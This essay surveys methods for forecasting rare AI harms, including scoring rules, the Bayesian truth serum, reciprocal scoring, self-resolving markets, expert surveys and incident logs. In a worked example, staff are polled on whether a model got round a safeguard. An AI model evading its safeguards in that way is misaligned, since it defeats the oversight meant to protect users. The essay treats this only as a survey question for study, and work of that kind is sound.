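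The price of a contract on a catastrophe can also differ from the risk that traders estimate. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the catastrophe happens, and all traders put the risk at 10% but expect money to still buy anything in only one catastrophe out of five. A trader who cares only about outcomes in which money has value compares a 2% chance of winning with a 90% chance of losing, and will pay up to 2/(2 + 90) of a dollar, or about 2 cents. If the economy would keep working after the disaster, the price can instead be too high, because people value money more when they have just lost a lot of it and may pay extra for a contract that works like insurance.

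The usual ways of scoring poll forecasts hardly reward skill on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 events that each have a 50% chance and 50 that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly and says 50% on the rest, for a Brier score of about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the 50% events, and scores about 0.10. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher. A company worried about accidents would much rather have the first, so it should score rare events separately.

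### Waiting for enough accidents

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a company's releases a 1% chance of an incident, and another gives each a 3% chance. The company would need about 260 resolved forecasts to tell who is right, which would take 65 years at four releases a year. Over 260 releases, the first forecaster expects 2.6 incidents and the second expects 7.8. If the company sides with the second whenever it counts six or more, it will be wrong about 5% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and about 20% of the time if it is 3%.

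Identifying good forecasters in general is faster. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a post on the blog Telling the Future by a Good Judgment Project participant, estimates that it takes around 100 different questions, five times Atanasov's figure. But people who forecast elections and interest rates well may not forecast accidents well.

Seismologists also struggle to tell which forecast of a rare event is better, even though they have far more data because they can divide a map into thousands of cells and forecast each one. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates batches of 2,000 to 20,000 cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, to see how often each scoring rule can distinguish between two forecasts. It recommends running such simulations before looking at real observations. A company could run one in a spreadsheet before starting a forecasting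 programme, and might find that the programme could never identify its best forecaster.

Forecasts can be judged fairly only if all of them are scored, including those about releases that went well. If forecasts are reviewed only after something has gone wrong, the fifth employee, who said 60%, will look like the only one who understood the danger, even if they said 60% about every previous model. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that this practice is bound to discredit even the most skilful forecasts when events are hard to predict.

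### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

If the outcome won't be known in time, an organiser can score people's answers against one another. The simplest method rewards people for agreeing, which discourages anyone with an unusual opinion from admitting it. The method in Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this problem by giving high scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted.

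Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The organiser divides the actual share for an answer by the geometric mean of the predicted shares, and takes the logarithm. The result is one part of the score for everyone who gave that answer, and the other part rewards accurate predictions. In an example from Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004), seven people out of ten prefer painting A and three prefer B. If the group had predicted 15% for B, the first part of the score would be ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 for those who chose B and ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19 for those who chose A.

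To see why honesty pays, suppose the company asks a large staff, "Have you seen the model get round a safeguard?" Everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 60% of staff have seen this or that 20% have. Someone who has seen it should now think the higher figure three times as likely as the lower one, and predict that 50% will say yes. Someone who hasn't should predict 33%. If everyone else is honest, the scores for each answer are:

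| | If 60% have seen it | If 20% have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "yes" | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for "no" | −0.34 | 0.24 |

An employee who has seen it expects 0.11 from saying yes and −0.19 from saying no. An employee who hasn't expects 0.05 from saying no and −0.28 from saying yes. Both expect to do better by telling the truth, and the organiser never has to find out what the model did.

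The argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and expect the others to be honest. Anthropic's survey of its staff had 16 respondents, so each answer changed the shares by about six percentage points. The method also can't detect coordinated lying, because the scores would be the same if everyone swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method in several studies, mainly with questions about what people recognised. Other researchers later found that it made people more honest in online surveys. Because an honest answer can still be wrong, the method is better suited to asking staff what they have seen or privately think, such as whether a model could replace a colleague, than to asking them for the probability of an accident.

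### Predicting the other team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes eliciting probabilities by dividing forecasters with good track records into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is. If you expect the other team to research the question carefully and report what it finds, your best strategy is to do the same.

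The method also works for questions about an unreleased model. Bets on such a model are void if the company holds it back, but the other team's median exists whatever the company decides. An organiser can therefore ask how likely an incident is if the company releases the model today with everything else unchanged, and still score the answers.

Other strategies can earn the same reward, though. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, only the last outcome is stable, assuming that everyone who does the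 modelling reaches the same answer.

Private evidence is a bigger problem for the company. If only the fifth employee has seen a failed test, the best prediction of the other team's median leaves the test out. Karger and colleagues' solution is to use large teams. If each person on a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, compared with 81% for a team of two.

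They tested the method with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned them to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on Brier scores, and the second for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third could win prizes only in a random draw.

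On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, ordinary scoring was slightly better than reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03). But the people in the second group were predicting the estimates of an outside panel that they knew to be skilled and that was presumably trying to be right. The experiment shows that a good panel's estimates can be used in place of the true answer when paying other people, but not that a group will stay accurate when its members have only one another to match.

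### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that scores forecasts against the last participant's report instead of the actual outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and state a probability. After each report, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few people get a flat fee, and a market scoring rule determines everyone else's pay.

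For example, suppose the market opens at 5%, the first employee moves it to 10%, and the last person says 20%. With *b* at $100, the first employee earns

100 × [0.2 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.90/0.95)] = $9.54.

If the last person had said 5%, the first employee would have lost $1.67. People make money by moving the probability towards the final answer and get nothing for leaving it unchanged. A group that repeats the opening number without thinking therefore earns only the flat fees.

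Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if people start from the same beliefs, reason correctly and have separate clues to the same fact. There must also be enough people between each participant and the last one for the last person's evidence to outweigh any attempt to mislead them. A group of five employees is too small, and employees who are each responsible for a different safeguard don't have separate clues to the same fact.

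The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria. Suppose everyone expects the final report to be 9%, because this is just inside the limit and management clearly wants to release the model. If the probability is already at 9%, an employee who believes 30% and says so will lose $13.04 on average. The last few people could report a different number without losing money, but their flat fee gives them no reason to.

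Self-resolving markets have done well in at least one experiment. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, compared ordinary markets with otherwise identical ones that settled on their own results. Matching pairs behaved more alike than random pairs did, and the two kinds were about equally accurate. He takes this to support the view that traders treat the question at face value, as in an ordinary market. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, because a price that depends only on itself is a bubble. It discusses a market on scientific replications that organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market's predictions were 75% correct, but the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so this is not evidence for self-resolution.

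People are probably most likely to take a question at face value when they don't care about the answer. Employees who know which answer their managers want can all give that answer instead of the one they believe. A company that scores people by how closely they agree with one another should therefore include at least some outsiders, and mix in questions that will resolve soon without telling anyone which questions those are.

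### Experts who didn't persuade each other

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters to estimate threats to humanity, using reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants had four months to discuss their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Delphi polls aim for much more convergence than this. People who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were, a mistake that reciprocal scoring penalizes.

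The institute has since started an ongoing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them about the same kind of catastrophe, but had them assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The table gives the median probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

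| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

From 2050 onwards, the experts' answers for slow progress resemble the superforecasters' 2022 answers, and their answers for rapid progress resemble the earlier experts' answers. Part of the original disagreement may therefore have been about how fast AI would improve. This is only a guess, because the panels had different members, but the first outcomes of the 2022 forecasts fit it. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

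The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved. This result does not justify giving more weight to the experts' views on catastrophe. People's short-run accuracy was also unrelated to their views on long-run risks. An organiser who weighted the long-run forecasts by track record, as the tournament algorithms do, would therefore have had almost no basis for raising or lowering the group's estimate.

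The format of a question can affect the result more than who answers it. When the tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates about human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When they gave similar respondents examples of unlikely events and asked for odds instead of percentages, the median was about a million times lower. No pooling rule could correct for a difference that large. Anyone who polls staff on rare harms should choose the format in advance and test a second one on some of the respondents.

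### Splitting a risk into parts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models achieved certain results in tests. Even at 1.5% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 67 years, so nobody will soon know whether these experts were right. But test results arrive within months. The institute found that the experts were underestimating what models could already do, so the 0.3% estimate may have been out of date when they gave it.

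A company that already scores its staff on forecasts of safety test results can use the same structure by also asking them how likely an incident would be after each result, and only their answers to that second question have to go unscored.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the risk further. Their models of cyberattacks multiply the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Nine security experts estimated how these factors would change with an AI model's benchmark scores. They followed a modified Delphi procedure, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), in which experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again.

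Murray and colleagues calculate a total risk from each expert's estimates, then combine the totals. This avoids the mismatch that comes from averaging the experts' estimates for each step, but errors still multiply. If an expert's estimates of all four factors are twice as high as they should be, the total is 16 times too high. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and more about harder benchmark tasks than easier ones.

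The nine experts assessed only one of the nine attack scenarios, and AI systems playing the role of experts estimated the rest. In the scenario both groups assessed, the AI estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, but the AI estimates of quantities were often much lower. The AI estimates were also less uncertain, particularly about highly capable AI, where the human experts disagreed most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for showing a company which factor its experts disagree about.

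### When the average expert expects a catastrophe

A much larger Delphi study gave much higher numbers. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to divide their probability for each of 24 AI risks among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

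If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. They clearly overlap, since an AI system that helps to design a bioweapon could count under more than one heading. But even the single figure of 21.5% is high compared with the forecasts of the institute's panel. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these forecasts imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, for an event that could be far smaller.

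Some of the gap must come from definitions, because the Delphi study counted intangible harms and didn't require a single event. Some may come from using the mean, which a few very worried experts can raise. People given five boxes may also tend to put a few points in each, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5% even in a scenario with reasonable precautions. Reporting a median, or using a second form with more boxes at the top of the scale, would have shown how much these choices mattered.

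Saeri and colleagues write that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary for the public, nevertheless states that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% risk over five years as intolerable. Those frameworks were mostly built for industries with records of past failures. A company also treats belief as frequency when it compares its staff's average estimate with a fixed limit.

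### What incident records can add

Counts of past incidents are a limited check on forecasts of AI harm because they don't show how often harm occurs per release or hour of use. MIT Sloan describes a public AI Incident Tracker that covers more than 1,400 incidents. That count can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists report more of its failures.

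A company can calculate its own rate of severe incidents per release, but not very precisely. One severe incident in 20 releases suggests a rate of 5%, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.1% to 25%. This imprecision matters because multiplicative pooling is very sensitive to the base rate. A company with no incidents would need 29 releases to be 95% confident that the risk is below 10%, and 299 to be 95% confident that it is below 1%. Even then, the next model may be more capable than the earlier ones.

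Records are more useful as a source of forecasting questions. Staff can forecast how many minor incidents of a defined type the company will log in the next 90 days, or how many reports an outside database will receive. These questions resolve often enough to show who is well calibrated about failures, which election forecasts can't do. The institute's panel similarly forecasts the cybercrime losses that the FBI reports each year. Losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

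A company's own log may be biased, though. In Schuett, Choi and colleagues' *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that AI companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Companies face the same pressure when they decide whether an incident was "severe" or "minor". An outside database reduces this conflict of interest, but may miss incidents that only the company knows about.

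The wording of the question needs as much care as the record. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this because the models had already been released. A company whose contract pays on "a severe incident within 90 days of release" could face a similar dispute over whether months of internal use by staff count as release, and should settle that before anyone makes a forecast.
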